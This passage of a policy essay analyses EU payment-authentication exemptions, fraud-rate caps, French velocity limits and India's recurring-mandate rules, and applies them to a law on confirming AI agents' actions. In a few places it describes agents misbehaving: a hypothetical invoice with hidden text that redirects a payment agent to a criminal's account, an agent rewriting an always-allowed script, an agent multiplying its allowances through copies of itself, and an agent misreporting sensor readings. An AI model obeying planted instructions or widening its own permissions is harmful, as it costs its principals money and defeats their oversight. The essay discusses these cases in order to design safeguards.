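- The business deploying the agent would pay if it gave the approver too little time or training, or too many requests.
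- The approver's side would bear the loss if the request was accurate and clear and the approver had a fair chance to check it. For an employee acting in good faith, that would mean the employer.

In the invoice example, the manufacturer both deployed the agent and employs the approver, so the only dispute would be with the developer. But in the chlorine example, the people who drink the water approved nothing, so an operator's approval should not reduce their compensation. The utility could compensate them first and then recover the money from the developer if the agent had misreported the sensor readings, much as a payer's bank refunds its customer before claiming from the bank whose name check failed.

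The burden of proof would decide many of these cases, because the companies hold the records. A law modeled on Article 55 could provide that a logged approval does not by itself prove that the approver was at fault. The developer would have to produce the screen the manager saw, the information the agent had at the time, and any warnings. If the screen had shown the supplier's account number as unchanged, the developer would owe the manufacturer €18,400. The manufacturer would bear the loss if the screen had shown the old and new numbers side by side, with a warning to phone the supplier.

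## Exemptions: who may skip the check and how they are exploited

The question of who pays for a mistaken approval arises only when a company has asked for approval, and the law lets providers skip the check for many payments. The technical standards list these exemptions. The most common one applies when someone taps a card in a shop.

An exemption lets the provider choose whether to apply SCA. A bank may still send a challenge for a €5 purchase if something about it looks odd. As the EBA and ECB point out, a provider that skips SCA is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it risks its own money when it uses an exemption.

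### The list and its limits

The European Commission set these conditions in Articles 11 to 18 of the technical standards:

| Exemption | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop (Article 11) | Up to €50, and since the last SCA either no more than €150 in total or no more than five payments |
| Unattended terminal for transport or parking (Article 12) | No maximum amount |
| Trusted payee (Article 13) | The payer used SCA to put the payee on a list |
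| Recurring payment (Article 14) | Same amount and same payee, with SCA for the first payment |
| Transfer between a payer's own accounts (Article 15) | Both accounts are with the same provider |
| Low-value remote payment (Article 16) | Up to €30, and since the last SCA either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments |
| Secure corporate process (Article 17) | Not open to consumers, and the supervisor accepts that it is at least as secure |
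| Transaction risk analysis (Article 18) | Remote payment that looks low-risk, up to €100, €250 or €500 depending on the provider's fraud rate |

Article 10 also exempts customers who only look at their balance or the last 90 days of payments. They must still authenticate the first time and again after 180 days.

The exemption for small payments has cumulative caps because a thief with stolen card details could otherwise make any number of them. The caps are looser than they look because the text joins them with "or", so a provider may count either the sum or the number of payments. A provider that counts only the number can let through five online payments of €30, which total €150, despite the €100 cap on the sum. One that counts only the sum can let through a hundred payments of €1.

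The cap's effect also depends on which payments the provider adds together. Online, the cap covers payments "initiated by the payer". In shops, it applies to each payment instrument, and the same card can be on several phones and watches, according to an entry in the EBA's question-and-answer tool. If the bank counts each device separately, a customer with a card, a phone and a watch has three allowances of €150.

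### Transaction risk analysis

Most exemptions depend on the kind of payment. The exemption for transaction risk analysis also depends on which provider handles the payment and how well that provider has kept fraud down.

The provider's software must give each remote payment a risk score based on the payer's past spending, the payment history of the provider's other customers and, in some cases, the locations of the payer and payee. The provider cannot use the exemption if it finds unusual spending or behaviour, unusual information about the device, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee.

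A clean score is not enough. The provider must also have a low fraud rate, which it calculates separately for cards and for credit transfers:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments

The fraud rate counts fraudulent payments even if the provider recovers the money. Its denominator includes payments made with SCA and those exempted under Articles 13 to 18. Each calculation covers 90 days. The EBA has clarified that providers calculate the rate once per calendar quarter and assign each fraud to the date of the payment. If a victim reports a fraud after the quarter has ended, the provider must reassess that quarter's rate.

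The fraud rate then determines the largest payment the provider may exempt:

| Largest payment it may exempt | Highest fraud rate for remote cards | Highest fraud rate for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

An acquirer that handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €1 million is fraudulent, has a fraud rate of 0.10%. It may exempt payments of up to €100, but its rate is too high for the €250 limit.

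This acquirer could not exempt the €180 coat. It would have to cut its quarterly fraud to €600,000 to do so, and to €100,000 to exempt a €500 payment. If fraud rose above €1.3 million, it would be over the limit for every amount. The shopper's bank could still exempt the coat if its own fraud rate were 0.06% or less.

A provider whose fraud rate rises above its limit must tell its supervisor immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. It loses the exemption for that range of amounts only after two consecutive quarters above the limit. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit, if it notifies the supervisor and supplies evidence. An auditor checks the method and the reported rates every year. In the first year, and at least every three years after that, the auditor must come from outside the company.

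Because the fraud rate covers authenticated and exempted payments together, low fraud among authenticated payments can hide higher fraud among exempted ones. Suppose half of a provider's payments by value go through SCA with fraud of 0.02%, and the other half are exempt with fraud of 0.10%. The overall rate is 0.06%, so the provider may exempt payments of up to €250, although the exempt payments alone would qualify only for the €100 limit. Providers already have to record fraud under each exemption, so a stricter test based on exempt payments alone would need no new data.

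### Whose fraud rate counts

Merchants have no fraud rate of their own under the technical standards. In *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, the EBA rejected a suggestion that wallet providers and payment gateways be allowed to grant exemptions based on their own records. Only the issuer and the acquirer can decide to use transaction risk analysis, and each relies on its own fraud rate, regardless of its contracts with other companies.

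A merchant with a lot of fraud can therefore benefit from an acquirer's low average. Suppose one of the acquirer's merchants sells concert tickets and takes €20 million in the quarter, of which €200,000 is fraudulent, a rate of 1%. The acquirer's other merchants take €980 million with €800,000 of fraud, a rate of 0.08%. The average is still 0.10%, so the acquirer may exempt purchases of up to €100 that look low-risk, both for a bookshop with almost no fraud and for the ticket seller, whose own rate is nearly eight times the maximum.

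The payment company Mangopay quotes the EBA as accepting that an acquirer may reserve its exemption for merchants that have agreed by contract to keep their fraud low. The fraud rate that qualifies the acquirer still covers all the payments it acquires. Mastercard's messages to issuers can also include the merchant's own fraud rate in one of five bands, the highest being above 0.25%, according to CardinalCommerce's technical documentation page *Merchant Fraud Rate Values*. With that information, an issuer could tell the ticket seller from the bookshop. But the field is optional and the acquirer fills it in, so it may be left empty for the merchants an issuer most needs to know about.

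The stronger safeguard is that the issuer makes the final decision on every card payment and bears part of the consequences. In the EBA's *Transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, a questioner proposed counting fraud only against the provider that granted the exemption, arguing that issuers would otherwise have an incentive to refuse exemptions that acquirers requested. The EBA nevertheless held that issuers and acquirers must each count all the fraud, including fraud on payments the other exempted.

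Issuers appear to refuse exemptions often. *PSD2* (2026), a report by Forter, which sells fraud-prevention software to merchants, attributes 27.8% of authentication failures in Forter's network to rejected exemptions, more than to any other identified cause. Forter presents this as lost revenue, but to a regulator it is also evidence that the customer's bank does not automatically accept exemptions requested by the shop's provider.

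### Optimisation, wrong labels and crime

It is tempting to call all clever use of exemptions gaming, but a regulator should treat some of it very differently from the rest.

Much of this exploitation is lawful. Forter describes a European clothing merchant that raised the share of eligible payments it exempted from 2.5% to 93%, and a travel company that went from sending every payment through 3-D Secure to challenging 7%. Forter also advises merchants with several acquirers to send each expensive order to whichever acquirer currently has the highest limit. The payment for the coat could then go to an acquirer that may exempt payments of up to €250.

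None of this breaks the rules, as long as each payment looks low-risk and the acquirer's fraud rate is low enough. The rule-makers may have hoped for it, since merchants now have a reason to identify their honest customers. But routing weakens the penalty for high fraud. When an acquirer loses its higher limit, its merchants can send their larger orders through another acquirer, whose average fraud rate may stay low enough for a while despite their fraud. Forter reports no fraud figures for the clothing merchant, so the merchant's 93% could reflect excellent screening or luck. Forter also reports that disputed payments fell fivefold at another customer, the travel marketplace GetYourGuide, with exemptions recommended for 72% of payments. But GetYourGuide replaced its fraud rules at the same time, which may explain the fall.

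Misclassifying a payment breaks the law. A provider that labels an ordinary purchase as out of scope avoids SCA and may also lower its fraud rate because, according to CardinalCommerce, the calculation excludes out-of-scope payments. Suppose the acquirer with €1 million of fraud relabels its riskiest €100 million of payments as out of scope, and these account for half of that fraud. It now reports €500,000 of fraud on €900 million, or 0.056%. The largest payment it may exempt rises from €100 to €250, although its customers have lost as much as before.

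Criminals don't need to deceive anyone to exploit exemptions, which may be one reason deception is so rare in card fraud. They can read the limits in the Official Journal and keep each purchase below them. The EBA and ECB say the high fraud rates on exempt remote card payments could mean that fraudsters target transactions likely to qualify for an exemption. They also suspect criminals of testing large volumes of card numbers to find payments that go through without SCA.

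### Fraud among exempt payments

Transaction risk analysis is the most common reason for skipping SCA on remote card payments. In 2024 it accounted for about 29% of the number of remote card payments made without SCA, and its share has been growing. Providers rarely use it for credit transfers, where the permitted fraud rates are much lower.

The EBA and ECB publish a fraud rate by value for each reason a provider gives. For remote card payments without SCA in 2024, the rates were:

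| Reason for not using SCA | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Secure corporate process | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Trusted payee | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Other, including out of scope | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Over the whole year the rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.17%, while the rate for all card payments, including those in shops, was 0.033%. Payments that providers had individually scored as low-risk had a rate more than twice that average, which is worrying.

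Contactless payments in shops and small online payments both qualify for exemptions because the amounts are low, but the fraud rate rounds to zero for the contactless payments and is 0.10% or more for the online ones. A thief in a shop needs the physical card and can use it in only one place at a time, whereas a thief online can have software try thousands of stolen numbers. A low maximum limits the loss from each payment, but it doesn't limit how many payments the software can attempt.

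### What France changed

In French data on exempt payments, the route a payment takes matters more than the exemption. OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from the French observatory for payment security, distinguishes exemptions that pass through 3-D Secure, where the issuer receives data about the device and the purchase, from payments that the merchant sends straight to authorisation.

In 2025, online payments with French cards had €85 of fraud per €100,000 when they went through 3-D Secure with SCA, and €52 when they went through 3-D Secure without SCA. Unauthenticated payments outside 3-D Secure, excluding merchant-initiated ones, had €486. *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (Beau and Lasalle, 2026), a press presentation, gives €305 for exemptions outside 3-D Secure, apparently because it includes merchant-initiated payments. On either figure, fraud rates were several times higher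 outside 3-D Secure.

Foreign merchants probably account for some of that difference, but the pattern also holds for purchases within France, where the fraud rate was 0.03% for exemptions through 3-D Secure, 0.06% with SCA and 0.13% for unauthenticated payments outside the protocol. OSMP concludes that exempt payments are still the least risky when the exemptions rely on 3-D Secure. As with credit transfers, authenticated payments probably have more fraud than these exempt ones because issuers challenge the payments that worry them.

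France therefore kept the exemptions and began to restrict payments that bypass the 3-D Secure protocol. Since June 2024, OSMP has asked French issuers to apply a "velocity limit" to these payments. The issuer adds up a card's spending at one merchant over the past 24 hours and rejects a payment that takes the total over the limit. OSMP lowered the limit in steps, reaching €0.01 in January 2026 for payments through acquirers in the EEA, which in practice stops ordinary purchases from bypassing the protocol. Forter dates the requirement to May 2025, perhaps because issuers were already rejecting most such payments by then.

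Merchants and criminals could still use acquirers elsewhere, so OSMP extended the limit abroad during 2026. It is €1.01 for nearby countries such as Britain and Switzerland, €100 for Africa and the Middle East, and €500 for Asia, the Americas and Oceania. The limit is also €500 for card numbers given by telephone or post. Most of the remaining exceptions for particular industries are due to expire by the end of 2026. OSMP says the main French issuers apply the plan correctly, but it is still urging some smaller and subsidiary issuers to do so.

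The early results are encouraging. The fraud rate for online card payments fell from 0.155% in 2024 to 0.124% in 2025, and the proportion of payments made outside 3-D Secure, not counting merchant-initiated ones, fell by 22%. The payments that remained outside were hardly safer, with fraud falling only from €495 to €486 per €100,000. Fraud rates inside 3-D Secure also fell, so there is no sign that the fraud moved there. OSMP credits its plan for the improvement, but the fall inside 3-D Secure suggests that something else helped too. The €0.01 limit came too late to affect these figures.

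A fraud rate can also mislead in the other direction. The value of fraud on telephone and postal payments fell by 7% in 2025, but honest payments moved away from these channels faster, so the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322%. An agency that looked only at the rate would have thought the policy was failing.

### Risk tiers for AI actions

A law on confirming AI actions would need exemptions too, if only to limit approval fatigue. The simplest design would copy Article 16 by exempting small actions and requiring confirmation for large ones. The fraud rate on small online payments is a reason to be wary of this design, because AI agents, like online thieves, can repeat a small action very quickly.

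If agents could pay up to €500 without approval, a criminal who had deceived the manufacturer's agent could collect the €18,400 in 37 instalments. An agent might also split up a large task simply because it works in small steps. The law would therefore need cumulative caps. The French velocity limit is a better model than the caps in Article 16, because it adds up what goes to one recipient in a day. The law should also add up payments by the account they come from, not by the agent that sends them. Otherwise an agent that starts ten copies of itself would have ten allowances, much as the customer with a card, a phone and a watch has several.

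Cumulative limits work for money and some other quantities. At the water plant, five successive cuts of 4% reduce the chlorine dose by almost a fifth, so a rule could cap the total change since a person last approved one. Such limits work badly for information, because an agent can send an auditor a harmless total and later, in separate messages, the rows that reveal each supplier's prices. No running sum would show when the messages together became a breach, so software would have to examine what the agent had already sent.

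Many products already use software to decide which actions a person sees. OpenAI's reviewing agent, for example, asked the user about only three of 720 actions. This resembles the risk score in transaction risk analysis, but to skip the check a payment provider also needs a low measured fraud rate, a payment below a fixed maximum and an audit of its figures, and it must cover the loss if it is wrong. A developer that grades its own agent's actions as low-risk, with none of these conditions, is like an acquirer that could exempt any payment it liked.

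A second party with a veto would help most. For the invoice, this could be the manufacturer's bank. The developer could ask to skip the finance manager's approval, but would have to tell the bank that an agent had prepared the payment, whether the account number was new and what the automated check had found. The bank could then accept the exemption or require a person to approve the payment. This would apply the French lesson that a company can skip the challenge and still share the data. It would not work everywhere, since when an agent acts on files on a laptop, only the user could veto the action.

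### Earning an exemption

Lawmakers could also let developers earn an exemption by keeping errors low. A developer whose agents rarely sent payments to the wrong account could let those agents pay larger sums without approval, but would lose that right if errors increased. This would give developers a reason to make their agents safer without dictating how they do it.

The payment rule suggests how to define the error rate. It should cover one type of action at a time, because a developer could otherwise dilute its errors with millions of harmless steps such as opening a file. Where possible, it should be measured by the value of the actions instead of their number. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments and one is wrong. If it splits each of the 99 correct payments into ten, the error rate by number falls from 1% to about 0.1%, while the rate by value stays the same. The rate should also cover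 only actions that nobody approved, since careful human approvers could make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Regulators should get error reports from the banks and businesses where an AI's actions take effect. A developer that would lose its exemption by finding errors has little reason to look for them.

Averages would cause trouble here too. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts its true rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, an agent would therefore need about 30,000 payments without an error. A manufacturer that pays 200 invoices a month would take more than twelve years to reach that number, while a developer with a thousand such customers would take less than a week. In practice the record would have to be the developer's, so a firm that gave its agent sloppy instructions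 would benefit from other customers' care, just as the ticket seller does. Developers could exclude such firms by contract, as some acquirers may, but would lose their business.

Payment providers keep their exemption for two quarters after their fraud rate exceeds the limit. That would be far too long for AI agents, because a faulty update can change the behaviour of every copy of an agent overnight. A developer should lose the exemption as soon as errors clearly exceed the limit, and a substantially new model should start again with a low maximum.

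### Harms too rare to count

The acquirer in the earlier example had €1 million of fraud in a quarter. The average card fraud in Europe in 2024 was €76, so that is about 13,000 frauds, more than enough to calculate a reliable rate. The same method would be unacceptable for a harm like poisoning a water supply, because thousands of cases would have to happen first.

Suppose a thousand water plants use the same agent, and it adjusts the chlorine at each of them 20 times a day, or 7.3 million times a year in total. Suppose also that the public would tolerate one dangerous error in 100 million adjustments, or about one every 14 years. By the same rule of thumb, the developer would need 300 million adjustments without such an error to show that the agent was safe enough. That would take 41 years, and the developer would have replaced the agent many times by then. After one year without a dangerous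 error, the true error rate could still be 40 times too high.

Measuring by value does not solve this. The agent's recorded harm would be zero until the first disaster and enormous afterwards, so the developer would keep its exemption until the disaster had already happened. Even a very long record would be little evidence of whether an attacker had found a way to deceive the agent and was waiting to use it.

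Regulators could count near misses instead, such as adjustments that the plant's staff reversed or an alarm stopped. These happen often enough to measure a rate, and a rise would be a good reason to withdraw an exemption. A low rate is a weaker reason to keep the exemption, because the errors that staff notice may have different causes from the ones they miss.

Under the exemption for secure corporate processes, a supervisor can judge safety before any harm occurs by examining the process and deciding whether it is at least as secure as the law requires. Credit transfers under this exemption had a fraud rate of about 0.0001%, although criminals also find such systems harder to reach. At the water plant, an inspector could check that a separate controller, which the agent cannot alter, keeps the chlorine dose within limits set by the health authority. The agent could then adjust the dose within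 those limits at two in the morning without waking anyone to approve the change.

A person should have to approve any change outside the limits, however good the agent's record is. Transaction risk analysis has the same kind of ceiling, since even a provider with no fraud cannot use it to exempt a payment over €500.

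## Standing permissions and payments made by AI agents

A standing permission is an approval given once to cover later actions within stated limits. Payers give one when they take out a subscription. A health authority gives one when it sets limits for a chlorine controller, approving thousands of later changes without seeing any of them. Most people who use AI agents will want to give them standing permissions, because an agent that asks about every step doesn't save much time.

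### Authenticating once for many payments

Suppose the shopper who bought the coat also pays for a gym membership, rent and electricity. European law lets her authenticate once for each and then pay repeatedly without SCA.

The €35 gym fee is a recurring payment. She authenticates the first payment, and later ones are exempt as long as the payee and the amount stay the same. If the gym raises the fee to €38, she has to authenticate again. Her bank requires SCA when she adds her landlord to her list of trusted payees, after which she can send him any amount at any time. The electricity company charges her card through merchant-initiated transactions. She authenticates the mandate, and the company works out each month's charge from her meter.

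| Permission | Who starts the later payments | Payee | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring payment | The payer, by setting up the series | Fixed | Fixed | At the agreed intervals |
| Trusted payee | The payer | Fixed | Open | Open |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | The merchant | Fixed | As the mandate allows | As the mandate allows |

The technical standards set no expiry date for any of these permissions. A merchant can also replace a strict permission with a looser one. If the gym doesn't want to ask its members to confirm price rises, it can have them authenticate a mandate that allows price changes, and then charge their cards as merchant-initiated transactions.

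PSD2 partly compensates for this openness with refund rights. If a payer withdraws consent to a series of payments, any later payment in the series counts as unauthorised, which normally entitles the payer to a refund. If a mandate did not state an exact amount, the payer has eight weeks to reclaim a charge that was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the contract. The electricity company can charge €90 instead of €60 in a cold month without asking, but it would struggle to defend €900.

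### Fraud under each permission

For cards, merchant-initiated transactions are the most common of the three, making up 22% of remote payments without SCA in 2024. All exemptions other than transaction risk analysis, including those for recurring payments and trusted payees, together made up about the same share. Trusted payees matter more for bank transfers, where EBA and ECB figures imply that they received about one in six of the remote credit transfers made without SCA.

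The table sets the two authorities' 2024 fraud rates for cards, by value, beside those for electronic money.

| | Remote card payments | Remote e-money payments |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 0.02–0.03% | 0.023% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13–0.14% | 0.074% |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | 0.12–0.15% | 0.049% |
| All payments of that type, with or without SCA | 0.033% | 0.018% |

Recurring payments, which are for a fixed amount, had about the same fraud rate as merchant-initiated payments when made by card, and a higher rate when made with e-money. A fixed amount gives little protection if a thief set up the subscription. The comparison is rough because different kinds of merchant use the two permissions, and some customers may report a forgotten subscription as fraud.

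Trusted payees look fairly safe for cards but less so for transfers. Exempt transfers to trusted payees had a fraud rate of about 0.004% by value in both halves of 2024, compared with 0.001% for all credit transfers. Large company payments probably hold down the overall rate, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But trusted payees could plausibly be riskier for transfers than for cards, because a shop that takes cards has had to find an acquirer willing to accept it, whereas a bank account can belong to anyone. If the caller persuades the retired teacher to add the "safe account" to her trusted payees, she will authenticate that step herself, and her bank may then let later payments to him through without SCA.

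### India's limits on recurring payments

India restricted standing permissions abruptly. It had required a second factor for online card payments since 2009. In August 2019, its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), issued a framework for recurring card payments. Cardholders had to authenticate when they registered a mandate, and could set either a fixed or a maximum amount. Their bank had to notify them at least 24 hours before each charge so they could stop it. Any payment above ₹2,000 needed its own authentication, a limit the RBI later raised to ₹5,000 (about €60).

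Much of this was sensible, but banks and merchants had to build new systems, and many were late. The RBI postponed the final deadline from March to September 2021. From 1 October, banks declined recurring charges from merchants that had not joined the system. Payments failed for streaming, newspaper and business software subscriptions that customers still wanted. These customers had to pay manually or register a new mandate, which worked only if both their bank and the merchant supported it.

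The RBI then loosened the rules in stages. In June 2022, it raised the limit to ₹15,000 (about €180) and reported that customers had registered more than 62.5 million mandates. In December 2023, it raised the limit to ₹100,000 (about €1,100) for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. In August 2024, it dropped the 24-hour notice for automatic top-ups of road toll tags and transit cards, because nobody knows a day ahead when the balance will run low.

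India's experience is better evidence about how to introduce limits than about whether they reduce fraud. A single ceiling was too low for an insurance premium, so the RBI had to add categories later. The toll tags are the closest case to an AI agent because, like an agent that buys when a price falls, they can't give a day's notice.

The October deadline also suggests that a law on AI actions could stop payroll runs and backups that people depend on if it cancelled all existing permissions on one day. It would be safer to let those permissions continue until their owners renewed them, up to a final date, and to stagger the renewals.

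### Why an agent cannot authenticate as the payer

When an AI agent shops for someone, the bank eventually asks for two authentication factors. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, points out that SCA assumes a human who enters a PIN, provides a fingerprint or responds to a notification. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also considers the requirements poorly suited to agents that make many payments for a consumer, and expects new rules on consent and authorisation.

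An agent could get past some of these checks, but they would then no longer be evidence of who is paying. Once the shopper tells her agent her PIN, she is no longer the only one who knows it. If the agent can read the passcodes sent to her phone, a correct passcode no longer shows that she has the phone. The agent has no fingerprint, and its typing rhythm differs from hers.

A purchase that the payer's own agent starts looks more like an ordinary online payment than a merchant-initiated one. Providers might still label it merchant-initiated, since those payments need no SCA, but this would put a new and untested kind of payment into a category that already has a high fraud rate.

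### Three ways to buy a coat

Suppose the shopper asks an agent to find her a winter coat for less than €200.

The simplest method is confirmation at checkout. The agent fills the basket and stops, her banking app shows the shop and the sum of €180, and she approves the payment with her fingerprint. Dynamic linking works as usual, and no law has to change. But she has to be available, so if the coat is on sale for an hour while she is asleep, the agent will miss it. She would also tire of approving payments if the agent made thirty small purchases a week.

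With a mandate, she would authenticate once and allow the agent to spend up to €200 at any of three named shops before the end of November. Her issuer would give the agent a token, a substitute for her card number that works only within those limits. Freshfields suggest using such tokens, limited in time and scope, as proof that the user has completed SCA. The newsletter Open Banker goes further and proposes that a single authentication could link an agent to its user, so that the agent need not repeat SCA for each transaction. That permission would be very broad without a ceiling and an end date.

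It is unclear how a mandate would fit current EU law, because dynamic linking requires a specific amount and payee, and the shopper has approved only a range. According to Freshfields, neither the British nor the EU rules explicitly provide for authentication by anything other than a human. The provider could still use an exemption for some purchases, but the payment would then be lawful because of the exemption, and the mandate would only be a private agreement.

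Limits on a token also don't stop the agent from buying the wrong item, such as boots instead of a coat, because the issuer normally sees the shop and the amount but not the contents of the basket. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to address this with signed records. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise, she signs her instructions beforehand, including conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent has to produce a basket that meets them. These records should help to settle disputes, but a person or a system still has to judge whether the item fits the instructions, for example whether a hooded raincoat counts as a winter coat.

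The other method is for the shopper to add a clothes shop to their list of trusted payees and let the agent buy there. This would use an existing exemption that has no limit on the payment amount, though not every issuer offers such a list for cards. The low fraud rate for trusted payees would not show that this is safe, because an agent that orders ten coats by mistake isn't committing fraud, so the rate would not include its order.

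A person who mainly wants to limit losses could use a pre-funded wallet, which Freshfields describe as a way for agents to act within a capped budget without approval for each transaction. If the wallet holds €200 and cannot refill itself, a criminal who deceives the agent can take at most €200. Unlike a mandate, the cap works even if the user's instructions are misinterpreted.

The shopper's bank needs to know that an agent is acting, whichever method she chooses. Many fraud systems raise an alert when a customer makes several payments in quick succession, because thieves do this, but a legitimate agent might do it too. Freshfields therefore recommends that banks also look at the agent's identity, its past transactions and the user's original instructions.

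### What card networks and regulators have done

In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both give an agent a token instead of the card number and let the cardholder set limits on its use. By 2026, all four global card networks had launched frameworks for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* reports that some online platforms have restricted AI agents, while others have changed their fraud and chargeback practices to accommodate them.

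In Britain, the FCA said in March 2026 that it would consider whether regulation had to change to support payments by agents, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July it published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, which recommended that the FCA "enable the foundations for agentic finance". The review drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and reports that one in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the review calls for consumers to be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority" and for each agent to have its own identity, which Britain does not currently define.

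Eight days after the review, the UK government published *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. The government has already committed to start revoking the SCA regulations so that the FCA can replace them with rules based more on outcomes. It also plans to let payment firms set up a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments of varying amounts. An agent could presumably use this standing permission for bank transfers. In a separate plan, the Treasury rated a "trust framework" for agent payments as a high priority, according to Pinsent Masons.

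In October, the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It set out its current position in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents. The regulator wants agents to have clear limits, according to O’Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. For now, each bank has to decide those limits for itself.

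That uncertainty could cost customers money. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. British law allows customers to consent to payments in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one. The owner could reply that permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is much narrower than permission to choose the recipient. The rules do not make clear which permission a customer grants by setting up an agent. Britain's refund rules for deceived payers may not help either, because they apply when a fraudster deceives a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived the agent.

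The wording of the permission could therefore determine who bears the loss. If the permission listed the suppliers' account numbers, it would not cover a payment to any other account, and the owner would have a much stronger claim to a refund.

### "Always allow" in other agents

Agents that write code or manage files have had standing permissions for longer, usually granted through a button. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a command permanently allowed that command in that project. For file changes, the permission lasted only until the end of the session, whereas a trusted payee has no expiry date.

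These permissions usually specify a command's text but not its effect. If a programmer always allows "python3 setup.py", the agent can later rewrite that file, and the permission will cover whatever the new version does. It is as if a trusted payee could become someone else and stay on the list. Anthropic's documentation also warned that rules meant to restrict a command's details, such as which website it may download from, are fragile because there are many ways to write the same download command.

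The broadest setting, which approves everything, contributed to most of the review failures that Zhong and colleagues collected. Yan's experiment suggests that narrower rules can also be unsafe. It is hard to foresee everything an agent might do with a permission.

Phones offer a better model in one respect. Since 2020, Android has automatically withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months, so the user doesn't have to remember that those permissions exist.

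### Terms for a lawful standing permission

A law could allow standing permissions for AI actions only if they meet certain conditions. Suppose the manufacturer wants its agent to pay ordinary bills without asking the finance manager. Its permission might look like this:

| Term | The manufacturer's permission |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Invoices from 40 listed suppliers, at listed account numbers, matched to an order and a delivery |
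| Ceiling | €2,000 per invoice and €5,000 in any 30 days |
| Expiry | Six months, or 60 days without use |
| Revocation | At the bank, with immediate effect |
| Fresh approval | Any new supplier, changed account number, higher ceiling or new power for the agent |

The purpose should describe the action by its effect, in terms that someone other than the agent can check. The bank can compare an account number with a list, but it can't check an instruction to "pay our usual bills". Conditions can also help, as in the UK government consultation's example of software that pays a supplier as soon as the business signs for the goods. In the manufacturer's case, that condition would stop the agent from paying for brackets that never arrived, as long as the agent couldn't sign the delivery note itself.

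The ceiling has to limit the total as well as each payment. A rolling period is safer than a calendar month, which would let the agent spend €5,000 on 31 March and another €5,000 on 1 April. Even then, the possible loss depends on how quickly someone notices. If the agent pays the wrong people for four months, the firm could lose about €20,000, more than the €18,400 invoice would have cost it. The firm should get a regular list of what the agent has paid. When the date of a payment is known, advance notices like India's would be better still, because the manager could stop the payment before it left.

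Shorter expiry periods increase the risk of approval fatigue. A firm with 20 standing permissions would have to renew them 240 times a year if each lasted a month, but only 40 times if each lasted six. People would probably click through the monthly renewals without reading them. A lawmaker could allow longer periods for small or reversible actions, and make unused permissions expire early.

Revocation should not depend on the agent. If a criminal has taken control of it, or it has handed part of its work to other agents, an instruction to stop may not reach every agent involved. The bank can refuse all payments under the permission, including those already scheduled for the next day. The law could also copy PSD2 and treat any later payment as unauthorised. The bank would then have to refund it, which would give the bank a good reason to make revocation work. For actions on files or accounts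 elsewhere, the service that holds them would have to refuse the agent's requests.

The hardest term to define is which changes require fresh approval. A new account number clearly should require it, because criminals alter invoices by substituting their own. A new version of the AI model is a harder case, because it may change the behaviour the manager approved. But developers release updates so often that asking after each one would teach people to click "renew" without thinking. A more reasonable rule would require approval when an update lets the agent do something new, and make the developer responsible for testing the rest.

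Authentication is most useful when someone grants or widens a permission. An agent that could add a supplier to its own list, or raise its own ceiling, would have no real limits. The rule that requires authentication to change a list of trusted payees would suit AI agents too, with the approval given on a device the agent can't control. The manager would also need to see the old and new terms side by side, because a mistake could affect every payment for the next six months.

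## Abandoned purchases and the cost of asking

Whenever a standing permission expires or an action exceeds its limits, the agent has to ask someone again. The finance manager loses a minute answering, and a shop may lose the sale of a €180 coat. Merchants have complained about lost sales since before SCA took effect, and many firms have tried to measure the losses. Most of the figures come from companies that advise merchants or sell them products meant to reduce them.

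### Four ways to lose a sale

When an issuer challenges a genuine shopper, the purchase can fail in four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | The shopper doesn't recognise the bank's page and closes it | A quicker, more familiar step |
| User error | She mistypes a passcode | A fingerprint instead of a code |
| Technical failure | The banking app crashes | More reliable software |
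| Refusal by the issuer | The bank wrongly suspects fraud | Better fraud detection |

The first three count as drop-off. Refusals belong in a separate category because the issuer may be right to refuse the payment. A payment also counts as failed when a thief can't pass the challenge, so a high failure rate could mean that SCA is stopping criminals or that it is driving away customers.

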